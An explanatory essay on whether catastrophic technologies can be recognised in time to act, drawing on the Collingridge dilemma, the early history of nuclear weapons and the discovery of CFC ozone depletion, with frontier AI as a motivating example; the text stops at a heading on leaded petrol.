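# Can dangerous technologies be recognised before they are built? The argument that warning signs arrive too late

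## What does it mean to recognise a dangerous technology in advance?

A catastrophic technology is one that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently wreck civilisation, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. Engineered pathogens and highly capable artificial intelligence are the candidates that governments and researchers now argue about most. In each case it matters a great deal whether anybody can identify the danger in time to act, and some people who work on AI risk think that probably nobody can.

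Their argument, in plain words, is that nobody will announce a world-ending technology. The people building it may not understand what they have made. If a few of them do understand, they have reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders will see a string of small oddities, each with an innocent explanation, and by the time the oddities add up to something nobody can dispute, the disaster will be under way. As numbered steps:

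1. Builders may not know what they have.
2. Those who know may not say so.
3. The signs that reach everyone else are ambiguous.
4. Protective measures take time.
5. So waiting for clear signs means acting too late.

In *Which Future?*, a talk on risks from transformative technology, Nielsen (2026) uses the phrase "Castle Bravo problem" for dangers latent in nature that people understand too late. Castle Bravo was a 1954 American bomb test that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb was inert. AI developers are routinely in a similar position. A frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time, acquires its abilities through training on very large amounts of data, and its developer discovers many of them afterwards. One way to discover them is a capability evaluation,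 a test (usually run before release) of whether the model can do something dangerous. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept that AI systems may have capabilities that their creators don't know about at first.

The second step, silence about a known risk, doesn't require a conspiracy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competitive pressure might lead a developer to release a system even after discovering a safety risk. In aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, liability and regulators make such a release very expensive, but AI so far lacks comparable mechanisms.

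Ambiguity takes more explaining, partly because writers use the terms loosely. A warning sign is any observation that should raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe, whether or not anyone notices it. A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry reserves the phrase for global catastrophes that make people worry about worse ones, but notes that some writers treat "warning shot", "warning sign" and "fire alarm" as synonyms. "Fire alarm" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is now socially acceptable. The essayist Gwern objected to the whole idea of warning shots after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023. In a passage that a reader quotes under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a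 conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether an event was a glimpse of disaster or a minor bug that a patch will fix, and since nothing terrible happened that time, the event cannot settle who is right. That seems correct about the public, but ambiguity comes in degrees, and an engineer with the logs may find an incident clear while newspaper readers are still arguing about it.

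Even people who dislike early regulation agree that protective measures take a long time to put in place. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now, but they also say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. They conclude that a government that starts this work only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to act proportionately.

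The argument still has a gap. Ambiguous signs and slow institutions make people late only if too little time remains to complete the protective measure once the signs become clear. Whether that is so depends on what people recognise, who recognises it, and the dates involved.

### What there is to recognise, and who recognises it

Recognition here means that a named group comes to believe, on stated grounds, that a technology is dangerous. That belief can concern at least four things: whether the technology is possible, how much harm it would do, how it would do that harm, and when it will arrive. People often get some of these right and others wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo knew that the bomb was possible and when it would go off, and they understood most of the mechanism, but they badly underestimated its yield. Believing that a danger is possible is enough to justify paying for research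 on it, but designing a safeguard usually requires knowing the mechanism, and deciding how much to sacrifice this year requires some idea of the date.

A new technology can cause harm through a familiar mechanism. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, argues that a disruptive invention does not change the periodic table, so a chemist can often predict what a new factory's waste will do without understanding the factory. The article's hard cases include newly identified mechanisms of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an invention, and diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI fits at least the last two.

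The groups that matter are the inventors, specialists outside the inventing organisation, governments and the public, and they can recognise a danger years apart. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, observes that in the early stages the consequences of a technology may be unknown, or known only to those closely involved in developing it, and these are very different situations for everybody else. A claim like "people knew by 1950" is incomplete unless it specifies which people and what they knew. For instance, a capability evaluation can show a developer that a particular model can do a particular harmful thing. The developer learns this before release but after the model exists, and nobody else learns it unless the developer shares the result or an outside tester runs the test.

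### The timing condition

The point of no return is the moment after which the catastrophe can no longer be prevented. A group's lead time is the interval between its recognition of the danger and that moment. Its response time is the interval it needs between recognising the danger and having an effective measure in force. A warning is useful to a group only if

recognition date + response time < point of no return,

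or, put differently, if its lead time is longer than its response time. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has a similar requirement among its criteria for a successful warning shot: the event must come before the window for an effective preventive response closes.

The condition can hold for one group and fail for another. In an invented case, a company develops a soil bacterium that makes fertiliser unnecessary. In March 2030 its own scientists work out from greenhouse data that the strain will eventually displace microbes that most food crops depend on. Farmers keep spreading it until June 2032, when it covers too much land for a recall to stop it. The company could halt shipments and destroy its stocks within three months. The agriculture ministry learns of the problem from a confidential filing in January 2031 and needs fourteen months to check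 the data and enforce a ban. In October 2031, after a season of failed harvests, the public comes to believe the strain is dangerous, and a new law takes eighteen months to pass and apply.

| Group | Recognition | Lead time | Response time | Measure in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors | March 2030 | 27 months | 3 months | June 2030 | 24 months to spare |
| Ministry | January 2031 | 17 months | 14 months | March 2032 | 3 months to spare |
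| Public | October 2031 | 8 months | 18 months | April 2033 | 10 months late |

The public in this story sees the danger eight months before the point of no return and still fails to prevent the disaster. Either of two changes would have prevented it. If the company had published its greenhouse data in March 2030 and been believed, the public would have had 27 months, more than enough for the eighteen-month law. Even with the failed harvests as the first public sign, a recall could have been in force by April 2032 if the law had already included a recall power that took six months to use. The same disaster can therefore look like a failure of disclosure or a failure of preparation, though nobody in it lacked foresight in the sense of the first premise.

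The table makes the ministry's position look safer than it is, because nobody living through these events would know that the point of no return was June 2032. Each group would have only a range of guesses about the date, so the condition becomes a probability of being in time, and a three-month margin adds little to that probability.

Ecologists face the same problem with regime shifts, which are large, abrupt and long-lasting changes in an ecosystem. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) studied these shifts in *Turning back from the brink*. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of their work, also titled *Turning back from the brink* (2010), it is often too late to avert a shift by the time the damage is apparent, so trial and error is a poor policy. Biggs and his colleagues' proposals address both terms of the inequality. They want researchers to define critical levels of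 an indicator in advance, instead of trying to detect a change as it happens, and they want policy processes to respond faster. Setting the level beforehand also partly answers Gwern, since it is harder to explain away a reading that one has already agreed to treat as alarming. But ecologists can learn from past shifts, whereas nobody has a set of past civilisational collapses from which to calibrate the critical level for a catastrophic technology.

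### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that warnings come too late may mean any of three things, and different evidence would disprove each one.

The strongest version of the argument is that nobody can know in advance that a technology is dangerous, because the danger lies in facts that no one has discovered, and cleverness or honesty would not help. A single dated document could refute this for a given technology, if it was written before the technology existed and explains the danger, its mechanism and the reasons for expecting it. A lucky guess would not count, and ruling out luck means checking how often equally confident warnings from similar people came to nothing, so the evidence has to include false alarms as well as successes. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković's reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (roughly, that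 continued technological development under present conditions will make the devastation of civilisation likely), proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. If Ćirković is right, the claim that nobody can know is also false in general. Even a rough map would be enough to refute it, but the map is still a proposal, and the burden is on its supporters to draw one.

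A more moderate version is that only a few know. The inventors or a small circle of specialists see the danger, but secrecy, commercial interest or technical difficulty hides it from everyone else. Evidence against this version would be outsiders who reached the same conclusion from public information at about the same time, or insiders who promptly told everyone. A private memorandum that surfaces decades later counts in its favour, and against the claim that "nobody can know".

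Another complaint is that many people recognise the danger in advance but lack the will or the means to act on it. Cases in which wide recognition led to an effective measure before the point of no return would count against this view. Cases in which everyone ignored a warning and no harm followed don't help either side much, since the danger may have been imaginary or people may have been lucky.

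These are competing explanations of any one moment, though each can fit the same technology at different times as knowledge spreads. Each calls for a different response. If nobody can know about the danger, the options are general caution or better science. If only a few people know, disclosure rules, outside testing and whistleblower protection become valuable. If many know and do nothing, more warnings will achieve little, and it is more useful to have a measure ready and someone with the authority to apply it.

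### The Collingridge dilemma

A version of this problem appeared in the academic literature on technology policy before the worry about AI, in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but Collingridge thought these two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, when change is easy, nobody knows enough about the harms to justify control, which is the information half of the dilemma. The power half is that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

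*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, changing the design and use of cars would have been simple, but no one could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. The harms are now well known, but changing the car means changing the many other things that have grown up around it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

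Collingridge gave up on prediction but not on control. He focused on the power half of the dilemma and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo it soon. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with this remedy. It also includes keeping several technical options open and being wary of large, capital-intensive projects that depend on specialised infrastructure, because these take longer to correct once a decision turns out to be wrong. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, has several of these features.

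Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money. Croy adds that a truly ignorant planner cannot tell which path is easier to correct, or how much to spend on keeping it correctable. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy's solution is to treat ignorance as always a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies fall somewhere in between. I think this is the better view, and it fits the earlier point that recognition can be partial, since one can know how a technology will cause harm without knowing when.

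The record of controlling technological risks since 1980 is better than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience has refuted the dilemma's most extreme form, citing civilian nuclear power, one of Collingridge's own leading cases. Knowledge of rare accidents was poor, but control was unusually good because engineers could build in several layers of protection and the risk was confined to a small number of competently run plants. With ordinary pollution, regulators typically started late and then caught up. The article cautions that this works only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

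For a catastrophic technology, the dispute is about whether control is still possible once the danger is clear. Collingridge describes late control as expensive and slow, but after a point of no return it is impossible. Correcting mistakes as they appear also requires that people survive the first one. Collingridge's advice still has some force here, but it becomes much more restrictive, because by his own standard people should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small, reversible steps.

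Writers on AI law now use the dilemma regularly. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, argues that AI makes it worse, because companies keep deploying systems in high-stakes sectors where the harm may come to light only after it is significant. The paper attributes the dilemma to human decisions and institutions, and therefore calls for proactive rules that adapt to new evidence. The European Union's AI Act met a small version of the problem during drafting. The 2021 proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI, and legislators had to add provisions for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, adds that states competing for advantage distort their own assessments of risk and learn less from each other's regulation, a difficulty that Collingridge's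 car did not illustrate. Rivalry can therefore both delay recognition and lengthen the response.

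## Who foresaw nuclear weapons, and how early?

The atomic bomb is probably the best-documented case of people foreseeing a catastrophic technology, because the physicists involved left dated letters, cables, patents and laboratory notebooks. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, so historians can compare what different groups knew at the same time.

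### Forty years of talk

Scientists were discussing atomic explosives within a few years of the discovery of radioactivity. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. H. G. Wells had read Soddy, and in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) a war fought with atomic bombs in 1956 destroys the world's great cities and forces the survivors to form a world government. Wells understood the politics of such a weapon much better than the physics. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) notes that each of his bombs is small but burns indefinitely, which makes old battlefields uninhabitable.

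Wells was one of many people who speculated publicly about atomic energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of such statements, which vary widely. One chemist wondered in 1900 whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected usable atomic energy, but only after travel to the moon. The physicist Robert Millikan trusted that the creator had made the world foolproof, and in 1936 Niels Bohr thought that the goal was getting more remote as physicists learned more. With so many incompatible views in print, somebody was going to be right, and a reader in 1925 had no good way to tell who.

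Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, made the most famous of these statements in September 1933, when he told a scientific meeting that talk of using atomic energy was "moonshine". Badash and colleagues quote him as referring to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", and with that qualification he was right. Ord quotes a blunter version without it. Rutherford also seems to have hedged in private. Around 1930 he suggested to the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

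Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that year, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper, and it irritated him. By his own account, he then thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a street. If an element absorbed one neutron (a particle that nuclei do not repel because it has no charge) and emitted two, each of those could set off another nucleus, and the number of reactions would double at every step. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilárd had read Wells the year before, and he saw at once that a chain reaction could be used to make bombs.

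Szilárd filed a patent in 1934. According to AI Impacts, his amendments that summer described the potential for explosives and the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that keeps a chain reaction going. The War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes a 1935 letter in which Szilárd proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that action would "appear to many people premature" until it was too late to act.

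The historian Alex Wellerstein is less impressed by the patent. He told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilárd had no element that behaved as required and no experiment suggesting that one existed. Szilárd was imagining the wrong kind of reaction, partly involving unstable particles, and planned to start his search at the wrong end of the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable. Szilárd had come to the same opinion by the last days of December 1938, when he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later he cabled London, asking it to disregard the letter.

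### From fission to Hiroshima

In between, he had heard about fission. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Ord reports that only two people, Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. Once physicists knew about fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week.

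They recorded their reactions at the time. Just after hearing the news, Szilárd wrote that the discovery might lead "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. On 27 January 1939 John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook that his group had agreed to keep the matter "rigorously quiet" because of its international implications. But the next day a Washington newspaper put fission on its front page, though it reported that the discovery had no present significance as a source of power. In February a science news agency ran a headline about an explosive chain reaction, and on 29 April the *New York Times* discussed large fission explosions.

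Governments also needed to know whether anyone could build such a bomb in time to use it in the war. In May 1939 a French physicist published a critical mass estimate of 44 tons, or 13 with a layer of material to reflect neutrons back. Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Britain, redid the calculation, assuming fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that fissions most readily. Their answer was "something like a pound or two", which an aircraft could carry. They sent a secret memorandum to the British government, which set up a committee. In July 1941 the committee predicted that ten kilograms would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and yielded about 13,000 tons, so the physics was good enough for planning, but the committee had underestimated the cost of the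 uranium plant by a factor of more than forty.

The American government had been warned earlier but moved more slowly. Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilárd and dated 2 August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs. It reached Roosevelt in October. He set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, but the whole programme spent $15 million in three years, less than a hundredth of what it spent in the next three. When the British sent their 1941 report, Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and won over more influential people. Wellerstein therefore doubts that the Einstein letter much affected when the bomb was built. The government fully committed to the programme in September 1942, and on 2 December Fermi's team in Chicago ran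 the first reactor.

| Group | What it recognised | When | Time before first use (6 August 1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and his readers | Atomic bombs are imaginable | 1914 | 31 years |
| Szilárd | A chain reaction could power a bomb, if the right element exists | September 1933 | 11 years 11 months |
| Nuclear physicists | Uranium might be that element | January 1939 | 6½ years |
| Newspaper readers | Large fission explosions may be possible | April 1939 | 6 years 3 months |
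| Roosevelt | Germany might build a bomb | October 1939 | 5 years 10 months |
| British government | A bomb could be small enough to carry | Early 1940 | about 5½ years |
| Fermi's reactor team | The chain reaction works | December 1942 | 2 years 8 months |
| The public | The bomb exists | August 1945 | none |

First use is only a proxy for the point of no return, which depends on what somebody is trying to prevent. Szilárd wanted to keep knowledge of the chain reaction from Germany, so for him the point of no return was probably 22 April 1939, when Joliot-Curie's group published its count of the neutrons that each fission releases. Ord thinks nobody could contain the news after the French papers. Most nuclear physicists had recognised the danger only within the previous three months. Szilárd had been worrying about it for five and a half years, but for nearly all of that time he could not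 name an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and senior physicists didn't believe him.

### The attempt at secrecy

Weart has reconstructed the episode from the surviving cables, and the attempt at secrecy came very close to working. On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, on other business, and didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that the idea had been dropped, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

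At the end of March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf finally cabled a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would settle who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support. Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it. The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late.

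Joliot-Curie knew of the danger, having predicted in his 1935 Nobel lecture that scientists would learn to produce nuclear "transformations of an explosive character". He still published, because he disliked secrecy on principle, thought a bomb was many years away, and wanted to be first, which would help him raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as he could tell, by two refugees on the margins of Columbia. A news agency had made things worse by wrongly reporting that Americans had already announced the key result. His April paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments about uranium, and it may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same.

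In a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Katja Grace checked the popular story that Szilárd predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report* summarises her findings. Szilárd was right about the chain reaction, the power of a bomb based on it (thousands of times that of any bomb then in use), and how much such a weapon might matter in the conflict with Germany. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. But his campaign against publication kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered, since the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

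The secrecy effort revived after Joliot-Curie's refusal, although the summary also says that it largely ended there. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and proposed that a committee of physicists screen papers on fission. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no government involvement. Szilárd had failed for five years to persuade his colleagues to adopt such a scheme, but they set it up in less than a summer once they felt that they were at war. Fear can greatly shorten the response time in the previous section's inequality.

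Some of the most valuable secrets date from that spring. Szilárd and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. Szilárd also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that in effect explained how to make what we now call plutonium. German scientists mismeasured graphite, gave up on it and came to depend on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant, which the Allies sabotaged. It is hard to say how much the secrecy contributed to this. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed.

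### Who made the decisions

The people who understood the bomb best had little say over it. Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and his science administrator Vannevar Bush told the physicists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking on the subject while the politicians spent very little time on it. Bohr foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union and wanted to bring Stalin's government in as a partner before anyone used the weapon. Roosevelt liked the idea, but Churchill rejected it outright. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to tell Japan the surrender terms in full and give it a chance to accept them before he used the bomb. The petition went through James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it, and Truman never received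 it.

Before that, recognising the danger had mostly made people build faster. Frisch and Peierls could think of no defence except the threat of retaliation with a similar bomb, so they urged Britain to start production as soon as possible. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and some Germans had probably had it too. Einstein regretted signing the letter once he learned how little Germany had achieved. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew, but that the scientists' foresight did not clearly do good overall. Spies also passed their technical work to the Soviet Union, which sped up the Soviet bomb. An early warning can therefore leave everyone else less time to act, which the simple timing condition does not account for.

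### Do insiders misjudge the date?

In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that key technologies very often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to the work. His examples include Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away but flew in 1903, and Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction.

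The first story comes from Wright himself. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he confessed to having told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and joked that he had refrained from all prediction since. This was an insider's forecast of a date, and it was badly wrong, but the evidence for it is his recollection, seven years later, of a private remark. Nor had he quite stopped making predictions. In January 1908, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he was still insisting that nobody else would solve the problem of flight independently in less than five years. The same letter mentions three aviation enthusiasts in France who had predicted two years earlier that somebody there would surpass the Wrights within three months, which was much too early.

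Early in 1939 Szilárd asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions, and Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission emits neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. This account comes from Szilárd, who was arguing with Fermi at the time and told the story long afterwards. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a recent retelling aimed at the AI debate.

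Fermi's ten per cent estimate was a probability about a fact of nature, given before anyone had measured it, and it included no date. He later recalled that slightly more or fewer neutrons could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. He ran the experiment, and by mid-March his group and Szilárd's had estimated about two neutrons per fission, which was barely enough. Fermi and Szilárd disagreed about how to act on a ten per cent chance. Szilárd said that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the worst. Rabi sided with Szilárd on this, arguing that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. The anecdote is good evidence of how experts treat small probabilities of disaster, but almost no evidence of how they forecast dates.

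The same history also contains better support for Yudkowsky. Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists in 1939 mostly thought a bomb, if anyone built one, would be the work of the next generation. In 1941 people in the American programme still thought bombs were probably too difficult to be worth pursuing during the current war. But late in 1942 Bush forecast that bomb production would start around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945, and the first bomb was ready in July 1945. He got the cost wrong by a factor of five, and Grace's interviewee thinks the date was accurate partly by luck. Even so, the insiders predicted dates poorly before the decisive discoveries and fairly well once the work was mostly engineering.

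Yudkowsky hand-picked the two famous anecdotes by starting from technologies that worked and looking back for somebody who doubted them. A fair test would count the errors in both directions among all the forecasts made in a given year, including hasty ones like the radium-powered cars that newspapers imagined in 1903 and the three-month prediction from France. Nobody has run such a test for this period. Ord concludes more modestly that a prominent expert's strong public dismissal is much weaker evidence than it sounds, and Rutherford's speech is enough to support that.

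A forecast can be reasonable even if it later looks wrong. Suppose a technology depends on an unpredictable discovery that has a 5% chance of happening each year. The chance that it still hasn't happened after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, and the average wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. A year without a breakthrough carries no information in this model, so after ten such years the average wait is still 20 years. A perfectly calibrated expert will therefore say "about twenty years" every year, including the last one before the breakthrough, and will look foolish in hindsight. The chance of a breakthrough within five years of any given forecast is 23%.

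If a breakthrough has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is twenty years. A safeguard that takes ten years to put in place still has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of coming too late. The model also stops applying when real evidence changes the yearly chance. A constant estimate for atomic energy was defensible before December 1938. After the discovery of fission, and certainly after Frisch and Peierls's calculation, the yearly chance was much higher, and an expert who had seen the evidence and kept saying "twenty years" was making a mistake.

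### Which version of the argument fits

The claim that "nobody can know" is close to correct for Wells's readers and nearly everybody else before 1939. They could know that atomic bombs were imaginable, but they had no grounds for judging whether Soddy or Millikan was right.

Szilárd's foresight is evidence against "nobody can know" and for "only a few know", but it is weakened because what he knew in 1934 depended on an element he couldn't name. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum doesn't have this weakness. It is dated more than five years before the first bomb was built, and it also predates the first reactor. It gives the bomb's mechanism and approximate size, with reasons. For nuclear weapons, it refutes the strongest version of the argument, that nobody can know.

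The physicists of 1939 fit the third version better, in which people see the danger and fail to act on it. Nearly all of them could see that a bomb might be possible, but they disagreed about how likely it was and could not all trust each other to stay silent. The American government also fits this version, at least until late 1941, because it received the warning and left it with an ineffective committee.

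The public is the clearest case of "only a few know", but in the spring of 1939 anyone could read in a newspaper that uranium might explode. Then the physicists stopped publishing and the army took over. By 1944 an ordinary reader could not find out that half a million people in total would work on the project, or that it was a year from finishing.

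## Which chemical and biological dangers were seen early, late or wrongly?

Chemistry and biology offer a wider range of cases than the uranium bomb, which nobody in 1939 thought would be harmless. Some of their worst products were sold as safer, and some experiments that badly frightened people turned out to be fairly safe. Thomas Midgley invented two of the best-known products. In 1921, as an engineer at General Motors, he found that a lead compound stops car engines from knocking. In 1928, according to a chronology of ozone research from the University at Albany, he synthesised chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Doctors objected to the lead almost at once, but nobody warned of the danger from CFCs for 46 years.

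### CFCs

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases that were poisonous or flammable, and leaks killed people. CFCs were neither, as Midgley showed an audience of chemists in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in aerosol cans, foams and air conditioners. Releases of the two main CFCs grew from very little in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a page from the American atmospheric agency NOAA.

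The gases were dangerous because they were so inert. Most gases that people release at ground level soon disappear, and the chemist Sherwood Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, lists the usual ways. Sunlight breaks up coloured molecules, rain washes out soluble ones, and the air oxidises almost anything that contains a carbon–hydrogen bond. None of these works on the main CFCs. They drift about for decades until they reach an altitude of 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone layer, where harsh ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

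Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, and the atom reacts again, so a single atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

In 1928, safety tests checked whether a gas was poisonous or flammable. Asking what it did 30 kilometres up would have seemed odd, and no chemist could have answered. The Albany chronology dates the first theory of how the ozone layer forms to 1930, and the first proposal that a catalyst could destroy ozone to 1950. Nobody could measure CFCs in clean air until James Lovelock built a very sensitive detector, which detected one type of CFC in every air sample from a 1971 voyage between England and Antarctica. According to The Conversation, scientists even then thought CFCs were harmless and useful for tracing the movement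 of air.

The claim that "nobody can know" was about right for CFCs in 1928 but wrong by 1973. That year two researchers considering volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle worked out the chlorine reactions above. Separately, Rowland had heard about Lovelock's measurements and was looking for a new topic. In Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*, he recalls of CFCs that "as chemists we knew that they would react eventually." His funder, the US Atomic Energy Commission, let him investigate on the condition that he used money from his existing work on radioactivity. Neither he nor Mario Molina, the young researcher who chose the problem from a list, had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry. They published their warning in 1974.

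Balloon samples confirmed the following year that CFCs break up at the predicted heights. Governments then acted in stages, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s*. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1978, Europe adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979, and the United Nations set up a working group in 1981. The Vienna Convention, a framework treaty with 20 signatories, followed in March 1985.

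Two months after Vienna, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from more than 300 units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Rowland calls this the greatest surprise of the story. He and Molina had identified the substance and the basic mechanism, but nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, and it was already large when Farman's team announced it. In September 1987, only 28 months after Farman's paper, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits. They could act that quickly because they had spent the previous decade on the science and the framework treaty.

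Two sources suggest different answers to whether the danger to the ozone layer was seen early or late. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, a case study of the Molina and Rowland warning, has "an Immediate Global Response" in its subtitle. Farman wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

By Rowland's figures, one of the two main CFCs stood at about 70 parts per trillion in northern air in 1971, 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987, when it was rising by about 10 a year. It lasts around 50 years on average, so the atmosphere was removing about a fiftieth of it, or 5 parts per trillion, each year. New releases must therefore have been adding roughly 15. To stop the rise, countries had to cut releases by two-thirds, but the Montreal Protocol, as signed in 1987, required them only to halve production by the end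 of the century. With releases halved to 7.5 parts per trillion a year, the concentration would have kept climbing towards 375 (7.5 × 50).

The Montreal Protocol worked because governments could tighten it, which makes it a good example of the correctable decisions that Collingridge recommended. Farman reports that by March 1989 ministers meeting in Brussels had accepted a complete phase-out of CFCs.

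The harm built up slowly enough to leave time for all this. In the thirteen years between the warning and the treaty, the concentration of this CFC more than doubled and the ozone hole got worse, but the damage could still be reversed. The gas's long lifetime also makes repair slow, since half of it is still in the air 35 years after the last release. The WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to WMO figures reported in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The 2026 hole was larger than average again because the stratosphere was unusually cold, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026). A single good year is therefore weak evidence of recovery, but the WMO expects the ozone layer to recover fully within decades.

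Farman was right about the luck, though. Industry chose chlorine for its refrigerants in 1928 for reasons unrelated to ozone. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel prize with Rowland and Molina, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine is far more destructive to ozone than chlorine, atom for atom. He thought that if industry had used bromine instead, a severe ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before anybody understood the chemistry.

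### Leaded petrol

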